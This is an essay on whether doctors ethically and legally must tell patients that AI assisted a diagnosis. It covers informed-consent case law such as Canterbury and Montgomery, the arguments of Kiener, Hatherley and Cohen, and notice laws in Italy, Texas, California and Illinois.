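*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* (Kiener, 2020) gives the fullest version of the argument from risk. Doctors must disclose a risk if it is bad enough and likely enough to matter to a reasonable patient, or to their particular patient. A concert pianist, for example, will care more than most people about slight paralysis in a hand. Even the best medical AI has risks that can meet this standard, so doctors must sometimes disclose them.

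Kiener describes three risks, all of them worse when nobody can follow a system's reasoning. One is an attack on the input, in which someone alters a few pixels of a scan and the system then classifies harmless tissue as malignant with more than 99% confidence. Another is bias, which a system can pick up from data that covers some groups poorly or from the prejudiced decisions of the doctors it learned from. He calls the third risk mismatch and takes his example from Caruana and colleagues, who studied systems that predict which pneumonia patients will die. The systems rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals normally treat such patients aggressively. But a doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of that rating would be withholding the treatment that lowered the risk.

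Hatherley's reply on attacks is convincing. He points out that criminals would mostly use them for insurance fraud, and that simple detectors catch such attacks very reliably. He adds that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, although it has shut down operating theatres.

He sees a double standard on bias, since doctors have prejudices too and don't disclose them. Kiener anticipated this objection, arguing that patients already know people can be prejudiced but tend to think machines are not, so silence about AI leaves them with a false belief. That may have been true in 2020, but it fits badly with the experiments in which people trusted doctors less for using AI. According to Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), only a third of US adults trusted health care systems to use AI responsibly. People who distrust AI this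 much don't need a warning that it is fallible, but they may not know which patients it fails. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, treats telling them as a matter of racial justice, arguing that people of colour should learn that the technology managing their health probably encodes past inequalities in care.

Hatherley also objects more generally that patients don't need to hear about small risks. If a risk is large, the hospital should restrict the system or stop using it, and should run silent tests and audits before any patient depends on the result. Asking patients to accept the risk instead would let the hospital avoid its responsibility for it.

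But many medical risks are neither trivial nor a sign of carelessness. A surgeon who does everything right must still mention a small chance of paralysis, and Kiener likewise means the risks that remain in good systems. It is harder to say what Maria would do with the information. Before a biopsy she needs to know how often spots like hers turn out to be harmless, and a good estimate already includes the mistakes of both the software and the radiologist. Her doctor would have something to add if the estimate didn't apply to her, for instance because nobody had tested the software on people with her lung condition. So the argument from risk can justify telling some patients about some systems, which is roughly what Kiener concludes but much weaker than the disclosure thesis.

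### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The argument from materiality goes further, because it implies that a patient who hasn't heard about the AI hasn't given informed consent. Hatherley attributes it to Findley, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. On this argument, patients must be given material information before they can consent, and information is probably material if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of them to decide differently. Many patients have strong feelings about AI, so its use is probably material.

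The best-known objection, made by Cohen (2020) in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, is that doctors already base their judgements on many things they never mention, including "vague memories from a medical school lecture", journal articles and how their last 30 patients did. If they needn't disclose those, why should they disclose an AI system? They don't usually discuss older decision aids either, such as the software that reads electrocardiograms. One of the Belgian patients interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues made a similar point, saying he doesn't ask plumbers about their tools. Another disagreed, and wanted to know both that the opinion was the physician's own and that AI had influenced it.

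The comparison works well for a doctor who looks up a guideline with an AI search tool, but less well for Maria's case. A half-remembered lecture is about lungs in general, while the software produced a finding about her lung, which makes it more like a colleague who has looked at the scan. Doctors often do tell patients about a colleague's opinion, especially when it differs from their own. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen himself asks whether a doctor who overrules an AI system must tell the patient. If the software had found nothing and the radiologist had spotted the nodule alone, Maria might well want to know that before agreeing to a needle in her chest, for the same reason she would want to know that a human colleague had disagreed.

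But people don't treat a computer as just another adviser. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, found that participants rated a doctor who made a diagnosis unaided more highly than one who used a computerised aid, but no more highly than one who asked an expert colleague. So participants marked doctors down for using a computer rather than for needing help. This doesn't refute Cohen, since the difference people see may not matter. But it means doctors can't assume patients would be as indifferent to AI as they would be to a textbook.

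Hatherley doubts that patients would react at all. He concedes that people avoid algorithms, but says there is no evidence that they avoid doctors who use them. The experiments by Chen and Cui and by Reis and colleagues have since found that people are less willing to see such doctors. There was already evidence when he wrote. In every experiment in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), participants thought the doctor who used no computer aid was the best diagnostician. Students imagined having a possible broken ankle or blood clot, and 74 patients in a clinic waiting room were given the ankle case. Some read about a doctor who used no aid, others about one who used an unspecified aid or an aid from a prestigious medical centre. In a further experiment, 131 medical students imagined a doctor who either used no aid, followed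 an aid's recommendation or defied it.

Still, Arkes and colleagues asked about the doctor's ability. A patient can think less of a doctor and accept the treatment anyway, as the German eye-doctor experiments suggested. Hatherley is wrong that nobody had observed this aversion, but he could be right that few patients would change their decision about a biopsy.

Even if many patients would change their minds on learning that AI was involved, Hatherley thinks this wouldn't create a duty to tell them. He asks us to imagine a homophobic society in which many patients would refuse treatment from a gay doctor. On Findley and colleagues' test, the doctor's sexuality would be material information, and gay doctors would have to disclose it. That is plainly unacceptable, so the number of patients who would change their minds can't be what makes information material.

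A doctor's sexuality has no bearing on the quality of a diagnosis, whereas software can make a diagnosis better or worse. A doctor, unlike software, also has a private life to protect. But defending the argument with these differences changes it, because the claim to know now rests on AI's effect on the patient's care and no longer on the surveys and experiments. Those studies can suggest what to look into and show doctors what patients would resent not being told, but someone still has to ask whether the patients have a good reason.

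Hatherley is too quick to deny that patients have a moral claim to know. He argues that algorithm aversion is irrational, so a reasonable patient wouldn't have it. But patients can reasonably be wary of a system when they don't know how well it performs, and some have specific grounds for doubt. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers may have barely tested a model on people who share a patient's language, symptoms or background. For such a patient, refusing may be a sensible response to missing evidence. What a reasonable patient would want to know therefore depends on facts about the tool, and an experiment that mentions AI without giving those facts can't settle it.

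### Other people's values, and reasons nobody can give

The argument from autonomy starts from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose together based on the evidence and the patient's preferences. AI can interfere with this if it brings in somebody else's values or gives a diagnosis the doctor can't explain. According to the argument, a doctor who uses such a system without saying so takes part of the decision away from the patient.

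Medical software contains value judgments. Hatherley describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by how long patients were likely to live, although some patients care more about quality of life. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, at some risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which some patients might be more anxious to avoid. Even a program that only marks spots on scans has a threshold for marking them. If its makers set the threshold low, it will miss fewer cancers but lead to more biopsies of healthy people.

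Hatherley replies that textbooks and doctors' judgements also reflect values and thresholds. A textbook can recommend the same strict control of blood sugar, and nobody expects the doctor to name the textbook. Patients can still choose according to their own values, as long as doctors know what a system favours and discuss the options properly. He also says disclosure wouldn't help when a doctor can't explain a diagnosis, because mentioning the AI wouldn't enable the doctor to say why it is one disease rather than another.

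He is right that a bare notice would do little. A cancer patient who is told only "We used AI" doesn't learn that the ranking favours survival over comfort, and a doctor who explains that trade-off has protected her choice even without mentioning the software. But his reply depends on doctors knowing which values are built into a system, and many presumably don't know the threshold in the software they use. A threshold may be just a number the manufacturer chose, without the reasons that doctors can often read and disagree with in a textbook.

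Hatherley also underrates what a patient could do with an unsatisfying answer. If Maria's doctor admits that the finding came from software and that nobody can say what it responded to, Maria learns that there is no human reasoning behind it to question. She might ask for another scan in three months or find another radiologist. Hatherley would say that the hospital shouldn't have relied on such a finding, and he may well be right, but Maria is in a better position to object if she knows.

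### A right to refuse AI

If patients have a right to refuse AI, doctors must tell them about it, since patients can't refuse something they don't know about. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed such a right in 2020. In its weak form, patients may refuse a diagnosis made entirely by AI. In its strong form, they may refuse any involvement of AI in their diagnosis or treatment plan. The weak form doesn't cover Maria, because a radiologist read her scan, so this argument for telling her about decision support works only if patients have the strong right.

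Hatherley concentrates on Ploug and Holm's most unusual reason for the strong form, a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A concern is rational in this sense if a person can explain consistently, in line with the evidence and the judgement of informed people, how society might end up in a bad state. Maria might worry that AI will outperform doctors and that a few companies will control diagnosis. She could then refuse the software even if she thought it would read her scan perfectly. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) therefore describe this right as protecting the citizen as a political actor.

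But people have rational concerns about much of medicine. Hatherley's example is managed care, in which US insurers control costs partly by restricting treatment. Many people have good reasons to worry about its effect on medicine, but patients have no right to treatment outside it. He leaves aside the five arguments that Ploug and Holm give for the right to act on such concerns, but it is hard to see how any of them could support a veto over AI without supporting one over much else in medicine.

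In *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024) defend a patient's refusal of AI software that helps fertility clinics choose which embryo to transfer, without asking whether the patient's concerns are rational. They argue that clinics should respect a strong objection to AI, just as doctors respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion whether or not they find the reasons convincing. This argument is attractive, especially for something as personal as choosing an embryo. But a patient who refuses AI is asking for someone else to grade the embryo or read the scan, whereas a Jehovah's Witness is asking doctors not to do something to their body.

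Koplin and colleagues note that a clinic may have no embryologist available to grade embryos by hand. Hatherley thinks this problem will grow as manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray and MRI machines. Hospitals would then have to keep a second set of equipment, at the expense of other patients, and staff who could still do the work unaided. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, asked what would happen to the right if humans lost the skill of reading scans. Another said it isn't really a right without an equally good alternative.

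Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, expects that Britain's National Health Service won't always be able to guarantee care without AI, just as it doesn't offer manual versions of processes it has already automated. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that patients don't normally choose how a laboratory processes their samples either. But Pruski also quotes World Health Organization guidance that nobody should lose access to essential services for withholding consent to AI.

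In an article about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, Temsah and colleagues distinguish a negative claim, to keep unwanted technology out of one's care, from a positive claim on a hospital's staff, time and equipment to provide an alternative. Negative claims can carry a lot of weight, but a hospital has to weigh positive ones against other patients' needs. They also think the strength of an objection depends on the interest behind it. A patient may not want the hospital to send her records to an outside company, or may belong to a group for which nobody has validated the model. These are better grounds than a general right to forbid whatever helps a doctor think. So a doctor who hears "no AI" should find out what worries the patient, explain which uses the hospital can avoid and what the patient would lose without them, and not punish her for refusing.

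This seems about right, and it applies beyond chatbots. A hospital can meet a specific objection with a specific remedy, such as keeping the records in-house or having a radiologist read the images first, without duplicating its whole service. The effort required also varies a lot. The radiologists in the German screening programme could probably have left the AI-supported viewer off for a woman who asked, but undoing the sorting of their worklist would have been harder.

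Ploug and Holm now doubt that a right to refuse AI protects patients very well. A patient who refuses avoids the AI's mistakes but doesn't correct them, and loses its benefits. As those benefits grow, patients may stop using the right. Ploug and Holm prefer a right to an independent second opinion, which a different AI system could provide. A doctor can reconsider a case, but a locked model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, so the second opinion couldn't come from the same system.

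Their argument supports a modest version of disclosure that Hatherley doesn't discuss. Suppose Maria takes her scan to another hospital and a second radiologist agrees that the spot is suspicious. If both hospitals use the same product, she may have heard the same mistake twice. To get an independent opinion, she has to know that software marked the spot, and preferably which software. This kind of disclosure doesn't depend on fears about the future of society or oblige a hospital to keep a service without AI. It matters most where patients can get second opinions and have time to do so, which isn't the case in an emergency.

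### Why borrowers and claimants have a different claim

Tom's refusal and Denise's cut did not need their consent. Their reason to know is that someone with power over them has made a decision that may be wrong, and they may be the only people who can spot the mistake.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a right to explanation because they have an important interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. To do this, people need to understand the rules well enough to plan around them, and a decision well enough to hold someone to account for it.

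Suppose Tom's file still contains a loan he repaid two years ago. If the lender tells him he owes too much, he can ask which debts it counted and find the mistake. Being told only that AI assessed his application would give him nothing to check. Denise's assessor may have recorded that she can get out of bed unaided, because on the morning of the visit she could. If she knows that this answer moved her into a lower band, she can explain that on most days she can't. She can also argue that the bands ignore the help she needs at night, even if every answer is accurate. That is an objection to the rule rather than to an error in her file, so she needs to know the rule to make it.

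So an explanation helps both of them most, but notice can help too. If Denise thinks an official weighed up her needs, she will naturally try to persuade the official that she is seriously disabled, which perhaps nobody doubted. She would do better to challenge the answers that the algorithm used. Ploug and Holm list what patients need to contest an AI diagnosis: information about the data, possible biases, how well the system performs, and how it and the professionals divide the work. The list suits Denise at least as well as Maria, and the letter hides the division of work from her.

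One could object that people need correct decisions rather than explanations as such. Many claimants will never read the letter closely, let alone write an appeal. An auditor who examines thousands of cases can discover that a system gives people with a certain condition less than they are due, which no single claimant could see. Explanations also have drawbacks. A simple reason may misrepresent a complicated model, and a lender that publishes its exact weights may teach applicants to manipulate their scores.

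These points count against relying on explanations alone and weaken any claim to see the whole model, but they count much less against telling people which facts about them led to the result. An auditor may never find out that Denise was having a good morning. She isn't cheating if she corrects a false answer, and if the stated reason is false, the agency should give a better one. The worry about people who won't appeal is more serious, and is a reason for agencies to check decisions without waiting for complaints. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* states that "information is not agency, and consent is not contestability", and an explanation does little good if nobody will act on the reply.

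### Does telling patients shift the blame to them?

Hatherley's last objection is that disclosure could harm the people it is meant to protect, because hospitals and developers might use it to avoid accountability. If a badly tested system injures someone, they could reply that the patient knew about the system. A respondent in the PEG-AI survey had the same fear about consent.

Kiener's argument makes the fear more plausible, although he favours disclosure. When a doctor's own prejudice harms a patient, the patient can complain that the doctor did something wrong. But if the patient has validly consented to AI, Kiener thinks, she has accepted the risk of its bias as part of the procedure and given up some of her right to complain later. He sees this as a reason to tell her, since she can't accept a risk she has never heard of. One could just as well conclude that nobody should ask her to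 accept it.

Kiener adds, however, that the patient gives up her complaint only if the doctor has met professional standards. A patient who accepts the risk of infection hasn't agreed to dirty instruments, and a patient who accepts AI hasn't agreed to a system the hospital never tested. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, urge bioethicists to separate autonomy from doctors' duties to do good (beneficence) and to treat people fairly (justice). A patient's permission concerns only her autonomy and can't make a dangerous system safe or a biased one fair, so the people who chose the system still have to answer for it.

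Pruski concludes that evaluation and regulation protect patients better than a burdensome consent process would. That is probably true, because Maria can't test the software herself. But regulators can't prevent every error, as Ploug and Holm point out, and a hospital can still tell patients about a system that a regulator has checked. Not telling patients would protect a careless hospital at least as well as telling them does, because patients who don't know about a system can't ask whether anyone tested it or suspect it when something goes wrong.

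Hatherley's worry applies most to forms that ask patients to accept the risks of AI. Some hospitals would no doubt like such a form, and an injured patient who had signed one might wrongly believe she had no right to complain. But the disclosure thesis only requires doctors to tell patients about the AI. If Maria's doctor mentions the software while explaining the scan and asks her to sign only for the biopsy, she learns about the software without agreeing to accept its risks.

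## Must a doctor tell a patient by law?

The general law of informed consent probably doesn't require a doctor to tell a patient about AI decision support. Legal scholars who have reviewed the US cases doubt that a doctor usually breaks the law by not mentioning it, and the leading British judgment doesn't clearly require disclosure either. But some legislatures have passed their own notice rules, so a doctor in Texas may have to tell Maria about software that doctors in many other places don't have to mention.

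### What doctors usually say, and what patients need to hear

According to Cohen, US states divide roughly evenly between two standards for what a doctor must disclose. Under the reasonable-physician standard, doctors must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would customarily tell them. Under the reasonable-patient standard, doctors must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant.

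The classic statement of the second standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. In 1959 Dr. Spence operated on his spine without mentioning that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could consider it, but the appeals court ordered a new trial.

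Most courts at the time judged disclosure by what doctors customarily told patients. The D.C. Circuit doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that doctors who testified to one might only be giving their own opinions. More fundamentally, letting the profession decide what patients hear gives it control over a choice that belongs to the patient. The judges didn't require doctors to list every remote danger, or dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection. They also allowed doctors to stay silent in an emergency when the patient couldn't consent, or when the information itself would endanger the patient, but not just because the doctor feared the patient would say no.

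Britain moved the same way in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in 1999, and complications left her son with cerebral palsy (Dorotheou, 2015, *Case Comment*). Her doctor hadn't told her about a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. The doctor's policy was not to mention the risk, because women who knew would ask for a caesarean.

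Earlier British judges had mostly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet about the risk. The UK Supreme Court replaced this with a two-part test. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material can't be decided by a percentage alone, because it also depends on what the patient hopes to gain and what the alternatives are. The doctor has to discuss the risks in a way the patient can follow, and can't replace that conversation with excessive technical detail or a signature on a form.

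The choice of standard matters less for AI than one might expect. The reasonable-physician standard is circular for any new technology, as Cohen points out, because there is no settled practice to measure a doctor against. Doctors apparently didn't tell patients about older computer aids, which suggests that this standard would also permit silence about AI. Maria has a stronger case under the reasonable-patient standard, perhaps strongest in Britain if she had told her doctor that she distrusts AI. But the judges in both cases were writing about the risks of a treatment and the alternatives to it, and neither judgment settles whether doctors must also tell patients how a diagnosis was reached.

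### Maria's claim, step by step

Suppose Maria has the biopsy, the needle collapses her lung, and the spot turns out to be harmless. Her doctor had warned her about a collapsed lung but had not mentioned the software. If she sues in the United States for lack of informed consent, she has to prove that the doctor had a duty to disclose, that what the doctor left out was material, that the doctor breached the duty, and that the breach caused her harm.

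The duty is easy to establish for the biopsy, an invasive procedure that needs her consent, but harder for the scan. Some states confine the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, and in *Canterbury* the D.C. Circuit tied it to a patient's decision about treatment. The radiologist who used the software probably never met her, and the doctor who did meet her may have seen only the radiologist's report.

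Maria could cite surveys to argue that the use of AI is material. In Briody, Singh and colleagues' *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, a questionnaire study at one centre, 96% of respondents wanted to know if AI interpreted their images, and most wanted to give verbal or written consent. But the legal test concerns whether the information matters to the decision about the procedure, and, as with the moral argument from materiality, a survey can't settle what a *reasonable* patient would care about.

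Maria would have a stronger claim if the software often raised false alarms in people with scarred lungs and her lungs were scarred. Her doctor would then have left out something about how likely she is to need the biopsy, which is close to the ordinary information about risks and benefits that courts already expect doctors to disclose.

If the information was material, the doctor's silence will usually be a breach. The exceptions don't help the doctor much, since Maria was awake, there was time to talk, and hearing about software was very unlikely to endanger her. The doctor's best defence may be not knowing that the radiologist used AI. The D.C. Circuit required only that a doctor act reasonably in the circumstances, and a doctor who had no way of knowing about the AI could argue that it was reasonable not to mention it.

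Maria has a collapsed lung, but the law requires harm from a risk that her doctor didn't disclose, and her doctor did disclose the risk of a collapsed lung. She would have to argue that the undisclosed risk was an unnecessary biopsy prompted by a false mark from the software. To prove that, she needs evidence that the radiologist wouldn't have reported the spot without the software, and often nobody can tell.

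### Why causation is usually the hardest part

Even then, Maria has to show that disclosure would have led to a different decision. Under *Canterbury*, her testimony that she would have refused is relevant but not enough. The D.C. Circuit thought that an injured patient's claim about what she would have decided was little more than a guess, coloured by hindsight and bitterness. The jury must consider what a prudent person in her position would have decided after hearing about all the significant dangers.

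A prudent 19-year-old might well put up with back pain to avoid a 1% chance of paralysis. It seems much less likely that a prudent person with a suspicious spot on her lung would turn down a biopsy because software noticed the spot before a radiologist agreed that it was suspicious. She might ask for a second reading first, but then Maria would also have to show that the second reader would have called the spot harmless, or that she would have avoided the biopsy for some other reason.

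The experiments with patients don't help her much, because willingness to follow a doctor's advice varied less than trust did. A stronger figure comes from a different use of AI, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by Travis Gilly, who reports that consent to such software falls from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients learn what the tool is, where the audio goes and which companies are involved. But more than half of the patients still agreed, and a patient who turns down a note-taking tool still gets the appointment, whereas Maria would be turning down a test for cancer.

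Some courts ask what the actual patient would have done, which can help someone with unusual but sincere views. The UK Supreme Court did this in *Montgomery*. The trial judge had found that Mrs Montgomery would still have gone ahead with a vaginal birth if told of the very small risk of a grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court instead asked how she would have reacted to the much larger risk of shoulder dystocia, discussed without pressure to accept the doctor's recommendation, and concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean. The trial judge had found her own testimony unreliable, so the strongest evidence came from her doctor, who had said that Mrs Montgomery would no doubt have asked for a caesarean.

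A similar change of question could help Maria. Being told that software marked a spot would rarely change a patient's mind, but being told that the software is usually wrong about lungs like theirs might. In a British court, a message she sent before the biopsy asking for no AI would also help her case more than anything she said afterwards.

If the radiologist barely looked at the scan and accepted the mark, Maria should probably sue for negligent diagnosis instead. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* that in most legal systems, clinicians who use AI must still exercise independent judgement. They think professional negligence may be the main issue when someone follows an obviously implausible output without proper review. Maria would then have to show that a competent reading would have spared her the biopsy, but not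 that she would have refused it if told about the AI. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, also lists claims against the hospital and the manufacturer.

### Is software like a substitute surgeon?

The usual cases about risk apply poorly to AI, so lawyers look for analogies elsewhere. Cohen finds the most promising analogies in cases about who treats the patient.

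In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient said he had asked for Dr. Pirozzi to remove his kidney stones. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated while Pirozzi was off duty. New Jersey's highest court held that patients have a right to know who will operate on them, and let the case continue. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's highest court required doctors to get the patient's consent before a non-doctor performs significant parts of an operation, if that raises the risk of injury. By similar reasoning, patients could perhaps also be entitled to know who read their scan, or whether an AI did.

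But both cases concern surgery, where patients often choose a particular person and expect that person to do the work. Cohen therefore imagines a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a diagnosis from a junior colleague. He thinks the patient's claim might succeed in a state that doesn't limit informed consent to surgery. He also thinks the comparison with AI gets stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the system's answer. Maria's case is weaker than that patient's because she didn't choose her radiologist, and the radiologist did look at the scan.

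Some courts in the substitution cases have treated an unauthorised substitution as a battery, meaning physical contact without permission. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), one surgeon began an operation that the patient had agreed to have from another, and a Pennsylvania court noted that a patient can recover nominal damages for battery even without an injury. A battery claim would spare Maria the problem of causation, but it is hard to see how it could apply to her, because the software never touched her and the doctor who put in the needle had her permission.

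Relying on AI can also be compared to inexperience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient lost the use of her arms and legs after surgery on an aneurysm, and Wisconsin's highest court held that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know how little experience the surgeon had with that operation. One could argue that a general doctor who relies on AI to diagnose like a specialist should likewise disclose that. In a Connecticut case, a dentist did not disclose, among other things, that she was unfamiliar with her equipment. A hospital that has just started using AI software is in a somewhat similar position.

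Most courts, however, hold that informed consent covers facts about the procedure and not about the person performing it. One Pennsylvania court even rejected a consent claim by a patient who had asked about her surgeon's experience and got a misleading answer, although it suggested that she might sue for fraud. A lawyer who bases an AI claim on *Kokemoor* is therefore extending a minority view.

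Doctors may also have to disclose a conflict of interest. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor did not tell a patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen cells. California's highest court held that doctors must reveal personal interests that may affect their medical judgement. Cohen thinks the ruling helps a patient whose hospital adopted AI to save money. It helps much less if the aim was to improve care, because the software then serves the patient's interest.

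Cohen also doesn't think that a system's opacity automatically creates a duty to tell the patient. Doctors prescribe drugs without being able to explain how they work, and patients accept this because somebody has tested the drugs. But any patient would want to know if a doctor chose treatments with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. On this view, evidence that the AI works matters more than whether anyone can explain how it reaches its results. That would support disclosure when a system is untested, though Cohen wonders why the law wouldn't simply require the tests.

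Cohen concludes that existing doctrine probably doesn't require doctors to disclose their use of AI. He thinks patients have a stronger claim when the AI is opaque, plays an outsized role, is used to cut costs or takes part in surgery, or when a doctor falsely denies using AI after a patient asks. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, reads the law much the same way in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She says that there is little case law and that current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases, though this could change if the patient asks directly or the AI plays a material role. As a matter of ethics, she favours "proportionate transparency", in which doctors explain more when AI has more influence on treatment.

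*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a *Michigan Law Review* Note, reads the same cases more boldly. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as important when hospitals substitute surgeons, let trainees take part or send scans elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez therefore argues that, under *Canterbury*, a non-human system's influence on a judgement is material whether or not it made the judgement riskier. The proposed rule would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it goes from a background tool to a meaningful participant in diagnosis or treatment, but not to explain how it works or offer care without it.

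This argument is better than one that treats all AI as a hidden danger, and the rule would be easy for doctors to follow. But someone has to decide when AI becomes a "meaningful participant", which is about as hard as deciding whether an output had material influence. Also, even if a court accepted that Maria's doctor should have told her, she would still have to prove harm and causation.

The Note's opening example shows how serious the second problem is. A doctor tells a patient that an MRI found no tumour, and the patient learns weeks later that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. The patient has good reason to feel misled, but after an all-clear there is usually no treatment to accept or refuse, and so no consent that the missing information could invalidate. Rodriguez also proposes to introduce the rule through professional guidance, hospital governance, product labels and decision aids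 for patients. These seem more promising than lawsuits because they don't require a patient to be harmed first.

### Laws that require notice

Legislatures can require doctors to tell patients about AI without making anyone prove what a prudent patient would have done. The table shows five such laws as enacted.

| Law | What triggers it | Main exception | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
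| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Use of AI in health care | None stated in the article | None stated in the article | October 10, 2025 |
| Texas, SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | None for human review | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation | September 1, 2025 |
| Texas, HB 149 | Use of AI in a health care service or treatment | In an emergency, notice can come later | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, after 60 days to fix it | January 1, 2026 |
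| California, AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a message about a patient's clinical information | A licensed provider has read and reviewed the message | Action by medical boards and facility regulators | January 1, 2025 |
| Illinois, therapy law | A therapist uses AI to support recorded or transcribed sessions | Physicians | Up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |

Italy's rule is the broadest and the vaguest. Article 7 of Law 132, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gives the person concerned a right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. The right is set out in one sentence, which doesn't specify who must inform the patient, when, or in how much detail. Another paragraph leaves every medical decision to doctors, with AI as support, so the right isn't limited to systems that act alone, and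 it would cover Maria.

It is less clear what an Italian hospital would have to do for her. Article 8 explicitly allows a general notice on a website when patient data is reused in research. Article 7 doesn't mention websites, so a patient could argue that she is owed something more personal, and a hospital could argue that a poster is enough. The hospital could also cite Article 3, which says the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act. The day after the law's publication, the doctors' federation, FNOMCeO, sent the heads of the local medical orders a circular, *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025). It repeats the right in one line and gives no advice on how to honour it.

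Texas's SB 1188 fits Maria's case best of the American laws. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on a patient's records, as long as they review the records the AI creates. They must also tell patients that they use it, even though they review its output, so the law covers ordinary decision support. Oddly, the duty falls on the practitioner who uses the AI. For Maria, that is the radiologist, whom she may never meet, rather than the doctor who discusses the biopsy with her.

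HB 149 covers more kinds of care but is more awkwardly written. The provider must give notice no later than the day the service or treatment begins. However, this requirement is in a section mostly about government agencies, and it uses a notice meant for people interacting with an AI system. Maria never interacts with the software that marks her scan. A cautious Texas hospital will probably tell every patient that it uses AI. That may satisfy both laws, but Maria would learn almost nothing about her own scan.

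California's AB 3030 covers messages to patients, except those about scheduling or billing, and doesn't cover diagnosis. If a chatbot sends Maria her results, the message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how she can reach a human. If a doctor reviews the same text before sending it, no disclaimer is necessary. This exemption makes sense if the purpose is to warn patients about unchecked text, but less so if patients have a right to know who wrote to them. It also relies on busy doctors reviewing each draft carefully, even after reading dozens that day.

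The Illinois law is the only one of the five that requires patients to agree before AI is used, and it is also the strictest about what counts as agreement. According to Gilly, therapists must disclose the specific tool and its specific purpose, and a line about AI in a general intake form doesn't count as consent. But the legislature left physicians out of the definition that triggers these duties, so a psychiatric nurse has to follow the rule and a psychiatrist doesn't. Gilly finds this hard to defend, since family doctors also hear about patients' anxiety and adjust psychiatric drugs. He adds that Texas expressly lets its public hospitals use the kind of boilerplate line that Illinois rejects.

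Hospitals have to check other laws too. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026), an October guide for hospital managers, also covers Rhode Island, and Colorado's broader statute will apply to health care as well.

Officials enforce all four American laws in the table and don't have to show that any patient would have chosen differently, so a violation is much easier to prove than a failure of informed consent. But the penalties don't compensate the patient, and HB 149 explicitly rules out private lawsuits under it. Maria could report her doctor, but she would need a different legal claim to get compensation for her collapsed lung.

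The statutes might help such a claim indirectly. In states with a reasonable-physician standard, a doctor who doesn't mention AI is legally safe largely because most doctors don't mention it. If notice laws make it normal to mention AI, a doctor who says nothing will find it harder to argue that silence is customary. Maria would still have to persuade a jury that a prudent patient would have refused the biopsy.

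## What do European laws entitle people to know?

If Maria, Tom and Denise all lived in the European Union, Tom could find out much more about his refused loan than Maria could about her scan. The GDPR gives people special rights when a computer decides alone, as it did in Tom's case, but a radiologist read Maria's scan and signed the report. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, will extend notice and explanation to many decisions in which AI only assists a human, though not to most software that reads scans.

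### Before and after the refusal

The lender must give Tom a first notice when he fills in the application. Under Article 13(2)(f) of the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data from someone has to tell them if it will use the data for solely automated decisions. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the decision could mean for them. Article 14(2)(g) requires the same of an organisation that gets the data from another source, as when the lender buys Tom's payment history from a credit bureau. The lender then has at most a month to tell him.

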